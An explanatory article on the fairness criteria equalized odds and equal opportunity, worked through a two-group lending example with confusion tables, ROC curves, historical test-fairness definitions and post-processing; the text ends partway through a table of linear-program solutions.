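# Equalized Odds and Equal Opportunity: Definitions, Relaxation and Measurement

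## What is counted when predictions for two groups are compared?

Equalized odds and equal opportunity are statistical tests of whether a system that makes predictions about people treats groups differently. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro defined both in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Each test compares members of different groups who had the same actual outcome. Equalized odds does this for every outcome, and equal opportunity does it only for the favourable one. Researchers apply these and related tests to predictions in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. All of the tests start from counts of people, and they differ mainly in which people they count.

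### A lender's prediction

A lender must predict which applicants will repay a loan. The features are the facts it has about each applicant, such as income, debts and past repayments. The true label, Y, is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. The lender's yes-or-no prediction, Ŷ, is 1 if the lender expects repayment and grants the loan. A classifier is a rule that turns features into predictions. The protected attribute, A, records which group an applicant belongs to, such as a race or a sex. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

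A lender usually computes a score, R, from an applicant's features, with higher values for people more likely to repay, and accepts everyone whose score exceeds some threshold t. Raising the threshold excludes more people who would default, but also more who would repay. The best threshold depends on how much each mistake costs. If a bad loan costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as a missed good one, the lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying, so it should set t at the score that corresponds to that chance.

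Those figures come from Hardt and colleagues' example, which uses American credit scores from 2003 on a scale from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly set the cutoff for prime-rate loans at 620. At that score, 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind over the next 18 to 24 months, but the chance of default on any single new loan was only about 2%. Someone therefore has to choose which definition of default to use as the true label before errors can be counted.

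### Two groups of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and we know who would repay if given one. (Real lenders don't know this about applicants they refuse.) In Group 0, 600 people would repay. The classifier accepts 480 of them, along with 80 of the 400 who would default.

| Group 0 | Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | Refused (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 480 | 120 | 600 |
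| Would default (Y = 0) | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

In Group 1 only 400 would repay. The classifier accepts 280 of them, and 180 of the 600 who would default.

| Group 1 | Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | Refused (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

This kind of table is called a confusion table. Its four inner cells hold the true positives (accepted, would repay), false negatives (refused, would repay), false positives (accepted, would default) and true negatives (refused, would default). "Positive" means coded as 1, not favorable. Many credit models code default as 1 because it is the outcome they are built to predict. In those models, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their textbook chapter *Classification*,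 call this reversal a frequent source of confusion. Throughout the lending example, Y = 1 means repayment.

Every commonly used rate divides the counts in some cells of the table by a total, and which total is used matters as much as which cells are counted.

| Rate | Divide | By | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all who would repay | all applicants | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 400/1,000 = 0.40 |
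| True positive rate (TPR) | accepted, would repay | all who would repay | 480/600 = 0.80 | 280/400 = 0.70 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | refused, would repay | all who would repay | 120/600 = 0.20 | 120/400 = 0.30 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | accepted, would default | all who would default | 80/400 = 0.20 | 180/600 = 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate | all accepted | all applicants | 560/1,000 = 0.56 | 460/1,000 = 0.46 |
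| Accuracy | all correct predictions | all applicants | 800/1,000 = 0.80 | 700/1,000 = 0.70 |

In probability notation, the true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), where the bar means "among those with". P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) looks similar but has a different denominator. It is the share of accepted applicants who repay, which is 480 of 560 (86%) in Group 0 and 280 of 460 (61%) in Group 1.

The lender wrongly refused 120 people in each group, but how the groups compare depends on the total by which that number is divided. These people make up 12% of all applicants in both groups. Among applicants who would repay, they make up 20% of Group 0 and 30% of Group 1, so Group 1 fares worse. Among applicants the lender refused, they make up 27% of Group 0 and 22% of Group 1, so Group 0 fares worse. All three calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and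 Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) associates rates that start from the true label with the viewpoint of the people being judged. Someone who would repay wants to know how often people like that get a loan. Rates that start from the decision suit the lender, who knows only the prediction when deciding.

Accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. Here it equals the true positive rate in each group, but only because the classifier correctly identifies the same share of defaulters as of repayers. A lender who refused every applicant in Group 1 would still be right 60% of the time, while turning away all 400 people who would have repaid.

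The acceptance rate equals the true positive rate times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times the share who would default. For Group 0 that is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56, and for Group 1 it is 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.46. A gap in acceptance can therefore come from different error rates, different base rates, or both.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove it

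An intuitive first approach is to withhold the protected attribute A from the classifier. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, or fairness through blindness. It is appealing because a rule that doesn't take race as an input seems unable to use it.

Other features can reveal group membership even when the data do not state it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system, trained on twenty years of loans with no mention of skin colour, finds that people from one postcode tend to default. If most residents of that postcode share a racial origin, refusing them loans harms that group, whether or not anyone intended it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness*, meaning that other features also encode group membership. They give redlining, the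 practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour, as a well-known instance.

A model can infer a person's group by combining many features that are each only weakly correlated with it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visiting Pinterest, which was correlated with being female in the United States, but too weakly to identify anyone's sex. A browsing history contains hundreds of such features, and a model that combines them can predict sex much more accurately. If a classifier was using the protected attribute and someone deletes that column, retraining tends to recover it from the remaining features, because doing so improves accuracy.

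Data sets differ a good deal in how much the remaining features reveal about the protected attribute. Researchers usually measure this by training a second model to predict the attribute from the other features and reporting its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, obtained 0.93 for sex in Adult, a widely used data set on incomes, 0.79 for age group in a German credit data set, and 0.69 for race in records from COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. On 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card records, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, obtained at most 0.65 for gender, and did better when the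 features included age and marital status than with financial data alone. They take this as proof that blindness fails, but 0.65 is closer to chance than to perfect prediction, and being able to predict gender from the data does not show that a model predicting default uses it.

An experiment by Ceccon and colleagues comes closer to showing this influence. They trained a classifier to predict high income without giving it sex as a feature. When they relabelled every high-earning woman in the training data as a low earner, but left the test data unchanged, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates rose from 0.08 to 0.55. If the classifier had been unable to distinguish women from men using the other features, the relabelling would have worsened its predictions for both groups. When they made the equivalent change to the COMPAS records, where the other features are less predictive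 of race, the gap barely changed (0.17 before, 0.15 after).

Deleting the stand-ins as well rarely solves the problem, because many of them also help predict repayment. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) observes that income, credit score and debt all correlate with race in the United States, and that lenders routinely use all three. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adds that length of credit history can improve an underwriting model but also reveal an applicant's age. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes adjusting such features rather than dropping them, because dropping them makes the model less accurate. Whichever approach a lender takes, someone still has to check who gets the loans.

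### Equal acceptance rates and their critics

The simplest test of the results is demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence. It requires the same acceptance rate in every group, whatever the true labels:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The lender in the example fails because its rates for the two groups are 0.56 and 0.46. It would pass a looser version that requires the lower rate to be at least four fifths of the higher, since 0.46 is about 82% of 0.56. Some researchers link this version to the "80% rule" in American discrimination law.

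Hardt and colleagues, building on Dwork and colleagues, called demographic parity seriously flawed for two reasons. The first is that it does not restrict which members of a group the lender accepts. Suppose the lender accepts 500 people from each group. In Group 0 it checks carefully and picks 500 of the 600 who would repay. In Group 1 it picks at random and accepts about 200 who would repay and 300 who would default. Both acceptance rates are 0.50, but someone who would repay has an 83% chance of a loan in Group 0 and a 50% chance in Group 1. The lender's records will soon show no defaults in Group 0 and a 60% default rate in Group 1. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the bad record can then serve as a reason for refusing Group 1 in future. This can happen without malice, since a lender with few past customers from Group 1 has little data on them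 and may be worse at telling its good applicants from its bad ones.

Their other complaint is that demographic parity rules out a perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A classifier that made no mistakes would accept 600 people from Group 0 and 400 from Group 1, and so would fail demographic parity. To satisfy it, the lender has to get at least 200 of the 2,000 applicants wrong, by refusing people in Group 0 who would repay, accepting people in Group 1 who would default, or both. Hardt and colleagues thought a predictor that matched the actual outcomes could hardly be discriminatory. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) summarizes the two complaints by noting that demographic parity can be too weak and too strong.

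Tim Räz reexamined both arguments in *Group Fairness* (2021). He judged the case against demographic parity rather weak and thought the criterion has a distinctive role. The story of the careless lender shows that equal acceptance rates do not guarantee fair treatment, but a fair system might still need them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge that similar arguments apply to other statistical criteria.

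The objection that demographic parity forbids perfect prediction (Ŷ = Y) when base rates differ depends on how far one trusts the true label. Mitchell and colleagues list reasons for leaving the label out of the test, and someone who accepts one of them in a particular case will not be troubled by the objection. The outcome may be unobserved or badly measured, perhaps worse for one group than for another. The difference in base rates may be real but caused by injustice. Or acceptance may be good for people regardless of the outcome, which is plausible for a college place but less so for a loan, since lending to someone who cannot repay can damage that person's credit.

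Hardt, Price and Srebro trusted the label, at least where it is reliable, and based their alternative on it. They still compared acceptance rates between groups, but separately among people with the same true label (one row of the confusion table at a time).

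## What does equalized odds require?

Hardt and colleagues (Definition 2.1) define a prediction Ŷ as satisfying equalized odds if it is independent of the protected attribute A conditional on the true outcome Y. Anyone with each group's confusion table can check this by counting.

### Independence within each outcome

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of group. Equalized odds requires this only among people who share the same true label, which is called conditional independence given the label.

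The 2,000 applicants in the lending example happen to divide evenly between those who would repay and those who would default.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 480 | 280 | 760 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| All who would repay | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would default, accepted | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Would default, refused | 320 | 420 | 740 |
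| All who would default | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Statisticians write conditional independence in three ways, each of which must hold for every group, label and prediction:

P(Ŷ | A, Y) = P(Ŷ | Y)

P(Ŷ, A | Y) = P(Ŷ | Y) × P(A | Y)

P(A | Ŷ, Y) = P(A | Y)

The equations are equivalent, so a classifier that satisfies one satisfies them all. P(Ŷ | A, Y) = P(Ŷ | Y) means that once the true label is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the decision. The lender violates this equation because it accepts 76% of all applicants who would repay, but 80% of those in Group 0 and 70% of those in Group 1.

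The product version follows from an ordinary rule of probability. Among people who would repay, the share who are both in Group 0 and accepted always equals the share in Group 0 (0.60) times the acceptance rate of those people (0.80), which is 0.48. If the acceptance rate did not depend on group, replacing 0.80 with the overall rate of 0.76 would give the same answer, but it gives 0.60 × 0.76 = 0.456. Under independence, 456 of the loans to people who would repay would go to Group 0, but the lender gives that group 480.

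Dividing both sides of the product by P(Ŷ | Y) gives P(A | Ŷ, Y) = P(A | Y). This means that under equalized odds, the decision adds no information about group membership once the outcome is known. If we know only that an applicant would repay, the chance that they belong to Group 0 is 60%. If we then learn that the lender refused the application, the chance drops to 50%, because 120 of the 240 refused repayers are in Group 0. Under equalized odds, it would have stayed at 60%.

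We can also draw the requirement as a chain, A – Y – Ŷ, with no line connecting A directly to Ŷ. The lines stand for statistical association, not causation. Group may be associated with repayment, and repayment with the decision, so group may be associated with the decision, but only through repayment. Hardt and colleagues wanted a definition that encourages using features that predict Y directly and forbids using A as a stand-in for Y.

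A classifier passes automatically if it uses only features that, taken together, are independent of group among people with the same true label. Income would often fail this condition, since one group may earn more than the other even among people who repay. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, give the general condition for a rule that always gives the same answer to the same features. The combinations of features that the rule accepts must be equally common, in total, among the repayers of every group, and also among the defaulters of every group. Training for accuracy alone does not select combinations with this property, so an exact pass is unusual unless someone aims for it.

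### The two equations for a yes-or-no prediction

With two groups, two labels and two possible predictions, the definition reduces to a pair of equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

Among people who would repay, conditional independence makes each group's acceptance rate equal to the overall rate, so the two groups' rates are equal. Conversely, if the two groups' rates are equal, the overall rate must match them because it is their weighted average. No separate equations are needed for refusals, since the acceptance and refusal rates of any set of people add up to 1. The equation for Y = 1 therefore requires equal true positive rates, and the equation for Y = 0 requires equal false positive rates. The lender fails both requirements, with true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70 and false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.30.

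A competitor with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups would satisfy equalized odds. From Group 0, it would accept 480 people who would repay and 80 who would default, as before. From Group 1, it would accept 320 who would repay and 120 who would default. Its acceptance rates would be 0.56 for Group 0 and 0.44 for Group 1, so its decisions would still correlate with group, but only because the base rates differ.

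Equalized odds can widen the gap in acceptance rates. Here the gap grows from 10 percentage points under the original lender to 12. Group 1 receives 20 fewer loans in total, because 40 more go to people who would repay and 60 fewer go to people who would default. Whether this is an improvement for Group 1 depends on how much a loan harms someone who cannot repay it.

The equations require each rate to be equal across groups, but they don't set its level. A perfect predictor passes, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, whereas demographic parity can rule it out. A lender also passes if it accepts everyone, with both rates at 1, refuses everyone, or decides by lottery. The original lender could pass by treating Group 0 worse. If it reversed one in six of its Group 0 decisions at random, its true and false positive rates there would become 0.70 and 0.30,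 the same as in Group 1. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat equalized odds as a constraint, and look for the predictor with the smallest loss from errors among those that satisfy it.

Equalized odds makes accuracy equal across groups within each outcome, but not necessarily over all applicants, which is how people usually calculate it. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" says that it makes accuracy equally high in all groups, which is true only within each outcome. For example, a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in both groups correctly classifies about 82% of Group 0 and 78% of Group 1. The figures differ because the classifier is more accurate for repayers than for defaulters, and a larger share of Group 0 repays.

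*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) restates equalized odds in terms of what happens to a model's overall rates when the mix of groups changes, as it might when a lender expands into another city. It holds fixed how features are distributed within each combination of group and label. If a fraction π of the people who would repay belong to Group 1, our lender accepts 0.80 − 0.10π of all who would repay. That is 76% at the present mix, where π is 0.40, and would be 71% in a city where π was 0.90. The rate is the same for every π exactly when the groups' true positive rates are equal. The same reasoning applies to false positive rates, so a classifier that satisfies equalized odds keeps both overall rates when only the group mix changes.

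### Scores and ROC curves

A lender that uses a score can change its threshold, and a classifier that satisfies equalized odds at one threshold may fail at another. We can apply the definition to the score itself by replacing Ŷ with the score R, which must then be independent of A given Y. This means scores must have the same distribution in every group among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. The groups' overall distributions may still differ, since a group with a larger share of repayers will have a larger share of high scores.

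The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the usual tool for looking at all thresholds together. Each point on the curve shows the false positive rate (horizontal axis) and true positive rate (vertical axis) that would result from accepting everyone with a score above a threshold t. If the threshold is above every score, the lender accepts nobody and the point is at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right, reaching (1, 1) when the lender accepts everybody. Scores assigned at random would trace the diagonal between these corners. The better a score separates repayers from defaulters, the more its curve bends towards the top left, where the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

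For equalized odds, we draw one curve for each group. The score satisfies equalized odds exactly when the curves agree at every threshold, so that a cutoff of 620, for example, produces the same point in both groups. Hardt and colleagues call such curves identical. Agreement at every threshold is enough because the shares of people above each possible score determine the whole distribution of scores. When the curves are identical, any rule that uses only the score also satisfies equalized odds, whether it applies a single threshold or, for example, accepts everyone above 700 and draws lots between 600 and 700.

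Two curves can lie exactly on top of each other without being identical in this sense. Suppose that, among people with the same true label, Group 1's scores run 20 points lower than Group 0's. The rates might look like this:

| Threshold | Group 0 FPR | Group 0 TPR | Group 1 FPR | Group 1 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 620 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 640 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
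| 660 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Every point on one group's curve is also on the other's, but at a different threshold. On a plot, which normally does not mark thresholds, the two curves would appear as a single line, and both groups would have the same AUC. But a lender that used one cutoff of 640 would accept 80% of the repayers in Group 0 and 60% of those in Group 1. Hardt and colleagues call such curves matching and point out that a score with matching curves may still be biased by group. The lender can correct this by setting the cutoff at 640 for Group 0 and 620 for Group 1, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Neither a plot without marked thresholds nor a comparison of AUCs is therefore enough to establish that a score satisfies equalized odds.

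If the curves have different shapes, separate thresholds give equal rates only where the curves cross. Everywhere else, the lender has to choose a pair of rates on or below both curves and use some randomness to bring the better-predicted group down to that point. For example, *Classification* reports that for American credit scores from 2003, the curves for different racial groups have roughly similar shapes, but the one for white borrowers encloses noticeably more area than the one for Black borrowers, so the two curves cannot match. A lower curve means that the score is worse at telling a group's repayers from its defaulters, not that more of the group default, because each rate on the plot counts only people with one true label.

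### Several groups and several outcomes

Nothing in the definition limits it to two groups or two labels. In the form Tang and Zhang use, the requirement for any number of either is that

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y)

for every group a, true label y and prediction ŷ. Suppose a lender sorts borrowers into those who will pay on time, pay late or default, and compares four racial groups. Among the people who in fact pay late, each group must have the same share predicted to pay on time, the same share predicted to pay late and the same share predicted to default. It is therefore not enough for the classifier to be right equally often in every group. When it is wrong, it must also be wrong in the same ways.

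With K labels and G groups, equalized odds requires K(K − 1)(G − 1) separate equations. For each of the K true labels, there are K − 1 prediction rates to check, because the rates add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others. Comparing each rate across the groups takes G − 1 equations. This gives 2 equations for the original lender, with two labels and two groups, and 18 for three labels and four groups.

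A tester who cares about both race and sex can treat each combination as a separate group. This is a stricter test than checking race and sex separately. For example, suppose four groups have equal numbers of repayers, and the true positive rate is 0.90 for white men and Black women but 0.70 for white women and Black men. The rate is then 0.80 for each race and each sex, and only the combined groups reveal the gap. *Classification* cautions that grouping people this way does not by itself address intersectionality, the idea that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups may face distinct forms of disadvantage.

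The protected attribute can also be continuous, such as the share of an ethnic group in a district's population, which Tang and Zhang mention. Equalized odds would then require that, among people with the same true label, predictions do not vary with that share.

### What a tester needs to know

The test uses only each person's group, true label and prediction, not the features, the formula that turns them into a prediction, or how the lender arrived at that formula. Hardt and colleagues call such a property oblivious, meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ, which is how often each combination of the three occurs. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the eight possible combinations are the inner cells of the two confusion tables.

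This was partly a practical choice. Companies often keep their scoring formulas and training data secret, as with the American credit scores, but an outside auditor can still obtain scores and compare them with what borrowers later did. The tester also doesn't have to decide which features are legitimate. However, the test cannot identify the cause of a gap, because it gives the same result for two lenders with the same eight counts, even if one uses race and the other uses only income.

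Equalized odds has several other names. *Classification* calls it separation, a term that covers scores as well as yes-or-no predictions and fits the chain A – Y – Ŷ, where Y separates the other two. Chouldechova calls it error rate balance, and Berk and colleagues call it conditional procedure accuracy equality. Zafar and colleagues, who arrived at the condition independently, named its violation disparate mistreatment. Sufficiency has a similar formula but is a different condition. It swaps the roles of prediction and true label, requiring Y to be independent of A given R.

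### Earlier versions in educational testing

Psychologists who studied school and employment tests had written down the same equations forty years earlier. The United States Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and federally funded institutions, and people soon asked whether standardized tests discriminated. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) trace the research that followed in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if it consistently overpredicted or underpredicted one group's later performance. Like sufficiency, her definition compares outcomes between groups among people with the same test score. Critics objected that it ignored the different false positive and false negative rates that arise when groups have different base rates.

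Richard Darlington compared several definitions in 1971 by expressing them as correlations. A correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no such relationship. One of his criteria was

ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(R, Y)

This is the same as requiring a partial correlation of zero between group and score, meaning that the two are uncorrelated once the linear effect of the outcome is removed. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between group and outcome and 0.5 between score and outcome. Darlington's criterion then requires a correlation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 between group and score, while Cleary's definition requires 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. As the test becomes less accurate, Darlington's criterion allows a smaller difference in scores between groups, while Cleary's requires a larger one. The two agree only if the test is perfect or the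 outcome is unrelated to group.

Darlington's criterion resembles equalized odds but is not equivalent to it. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the two coincide when all three variables follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables), but a variable that records which of two groups a person belongs to cannot be normally distributed. The lender in the running example meets Darlington's criterion but fails both equations of equalized odds. Its correlations are almost exactly those in the last paragraph (0.2 between group and repayment, 0.5 between decision and repayment, and 0.1 between group and decision), and the partial correlation is exactly zero. Yet the lender favours Group 0 by 10 percentage points among people who would repay, and Group 1 by 10 points among people who would default. These differences cancel when they are combined into a single correlation.

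In *Bias in Selection* (1973), Nancy Cole made equal true positive rates the criterion of fairness. She argued that people who could succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. In one of her examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority could succeed. Choosing the applicants with the highest predicted performance selects 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority. Under Cole's criterion, 16.4% of the minority are selected, and applicants who could succeed have a 32% chance of selection in both groups. She held that if a test predicts poorly for one group, the institution should bear the burden, since it can look for a better test and the applicants cannot. Hardt and colleagues later defended equalized odds on similar grounds.

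In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring equal true negative rates as well as equal true positive rates. The true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate, so this is equalized odds for a yes-or-no decision. They did not recommend it, in part because they believed it also required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as an error. The competitor described above is a counterexample, with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups, but base rates of 0.60 and 0.40.

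By then there were many competing definitions and no agreed way to choose among them. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, already distinguished four models of fair selection. Darlington had shown that the definitions conflict except in special cases, and several of the researchers concluded that choosing between them required value judgments that could not be derived from statistics. Petersen and Novick proposed dropping such criteria and instead maximizing expected benefit, with an explicit value placed on reducing disadvantage. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that work on quantitative definitions all but stopped after 1976. The US Federal Aviation Administration still needed a criterion for its air traffic controller training programme, which came under new federal guidelines. For this purpose, Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining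 Test Fairness*, compared equal true positive rates with two other criteria on simulated groups drawn from the same population. She found no statistical reason to prefer any of the three and left the decision to the tester's judgment.

Researchers also disagreed about what to condition on. Darlington had reasoned that ability affects test performance, so group should make no further difference to the score after allowing for ability. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt replied that testers do not usually observe ability. They observe a later stand-in, such as college grades four years on, which cannot have caused the result of an entrance exam. The objection applies to loans too, since repayment comes after the score. It does not change how equalized odds is calculated, but it weakens the argument that any remaining link between group and score must be a fault in the score.

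Test designers applied the same formula to single questions. In 1979, Janice Scheuneman defined an unbiased question as one that people of equal ability are equally likely to answer correctly, whatever their group. This is conditional independence again, with the answer in place of the prediction and ability in place of the outcome. Because designers cannot observe ability directly, they usually use the score on the whole test instead. They still use this method to find questions that need review.

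In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank each candidate against others of the same ethnic group, which has much the same effect as setting a different threshold for each group. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Hardt, Price and Srebro cited none of the testing literature when they published their definitions in 2016, though they gave equal true positive rates the same name as Cole had, equal opportunity.

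## How does equal opportunity weaken equalized odds, and what does that change?

Equal opportunity keeps one of the two equations of equalized odds and drops the other. By Definition 2.2 of Hardt and colleagues, a yes-or-no prediction satisfies equal opportunity if

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equal opportunity requires all groups to have the same true positive rate, and therefore the same false negative rate. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, calls this condition equalized opportunity.

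Equal opportunity assumes that Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. It places no condition on how the lender treats people who would default. The lender in the running example does not satisfy equal opportunity, because it accepts 80% of the repayers in Group 0 and 70% of those in Group 1.

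### Independence among repayers only

Equal opportunity requires the decision to be independent of group only among people who would repay. It allows any relationship between group and decision among defaulters, so the chain A – Y – Ŷ no longer has to hold.

Every classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, since equalized odds requires the equation above and one more. The converse is false. Suppose a lender makes perfect decisions in Group 0 and accepts everyone in Group 1. All 1,000 people who would repay get a loan, so the true positive rate is 1 in both groups and the lender satisfies equal opportunity. But it accepts none of the 400 defaulters in Group 0 and all 600 in Group 1, so the false positive rates are 0 and 1, the largest possible gap. Equal opportunity therefore allows a lender not to screen one of the groups at all, which in this example leaves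 600 people with loans they cannot repay.

Ramnarayan recommends equal opportunity when wrongly refusing people is the main worry. Both it and equalized odds require equal false negative rates, but he points out that equal rates mean equal harm only if each mistake does the same damage. An extra dollar usually matters more to someone poor than to someone rich, so if Group 1 has lower incomes, refusing 30% of its applicants who would repay hurts more than refusing 30% of those in Group 0. Ramnarayan proposes grouping applicants by income and weighting the mistakes accordingly. This requires estimating how much each refusal hurts, and the number of labelled examples needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of personal attributes that affect the harm.

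### Which outcome is the favourable one?

Whether a classifier satisfies equalized odds doesn't depend on which outcome we code as 1. Swapping the codes for both label and prediction exchanges the true positive and true negative rates, and equalized odds requires each rate to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity requires this only of the true positive rate, so a classifier can satisfy it under one coding and fail it under the other.

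Suppose a lender's true positive rates are 0.70 in both groups and its false positive rates are 0.175 and 0.30, with repayment as the positive outcome. The lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But if the data code default as 1, software that compares "true positive rates" will compare the shares of defaulters the lender refused, which are 0.825 and 0.70, and report a violation of 0.125. Both lending data sets in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) code default as 1.

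In criminal justice, Y = 1 usually means that a defendant reoffended and Ŷ = 1 that the tool marked the defendant as high risk. The people with the strongest claim to a favourable decision are those who would not reoffend, so the idea behind equal opportunity here requires equal false positive rates. ProPublica, in figures that Ramnarayan quotes, found that COMPAS had marked 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23% of white ones. It had also marked 28% of Black reoffenders as low risk, against 48% of white ones. Definition 2.2, applied mechanically, would instead compare the true positive rates, which are 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white ones. In lending, a higher true positive rate is an advantage to a group, but here it means that the tool flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

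Papers use the term "equality of opportunity" differently. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, uses it for equal false positive rates in the context of reoffending. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reserves it for equal true positive rates and calls equal false positive rates "predictive equality", so the two together make up equalized odds. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, define equalized odds in the usual way but say that a classifier that meets it satisfies equality of opportunity. Before comparing results from different papers, a reader has to check which rate each paper equalized and which outcome it labeled 1.

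### Adjusting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues published their definitions along with a post-processing method for satisfying them, which adjusts the output of a trained classifier. The result is a derived predictor, a new prediction that depends only on the old prediction or score, the person's group and possibly a random draw. The lender needs to know how often each combination of label, group and prediction occurs to design a derived predictor, but needs only each applicant's old prediction and group to use it. The method therefore requires the lender to take group membership into account when it makes decisions.

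With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, four probabilities describe every possible derived predictor. Let p₀ be the chance that the new rule accepts someone in Group 0 whom the original classifier accepted, and q₀ the chance that it accepts someone in Group 0 whom the classifier refused. Let p₁ and q₁ be the same chances for Group 1. The new rates are then

Group 0: TPR = 0.80p₀ + 0.20q₀ and FPR = 0.20p₀ + 0.80q₀

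Group 1: TPR = 0.70p₁ + 0.30q₁ and FPR = 0.30p₁ + 0.70q₁

We can plot the false and true positive rates the lender can reach in each group on the same axes as an ROC curve. In Group 0, keeping every decision gives the point (0.20, 0.80), and reversing every decision gives (0.80, 0.20). Refusing everyone gives (0, 0), and accepting everyone gives (1, 1). The lender can reach any point in the quadrilateral with those corners by choosing among these four policies at random, and no derived predictor can reach a point outside it. The quadrilateral for Group 1 has corners at (0.30, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.30) instead, and lies inside the one for Group 0 because the classifier is less accurate for Group 1.

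Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and that pair of rates must be achievable for both groups. Equal opportunity requires only that their true positive rates be equal.

Suppose that both kinds of mistake cost the same, so that the lender wants as few mistakes as possible. The number of mistakes among the 2,000 applicants is

1,000 − 400p₀ + 200q₀ − 100p₁ + 300q₁

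A lender who refuses everyone makes 1,000 mistakes, one for each person who would repay. Accepting the 560 people in Group 0 whom the classifier accepted corrects 480 of those mistakes and adds 80 new ones, which accounts for the 400. The other terms follow in the same way. Since the number of mistakes and the fairness conditions are all linear in the four probabilities, finding the best rule is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly. It has these solutions:

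| Constraint | p₀ | q₀ | p₁ | q₁ | TPR (Groups 0, 1) | FPR (Groups 0, 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.750 |
| Equal opportunity | 7/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.175, 0.30 | 0.725 |
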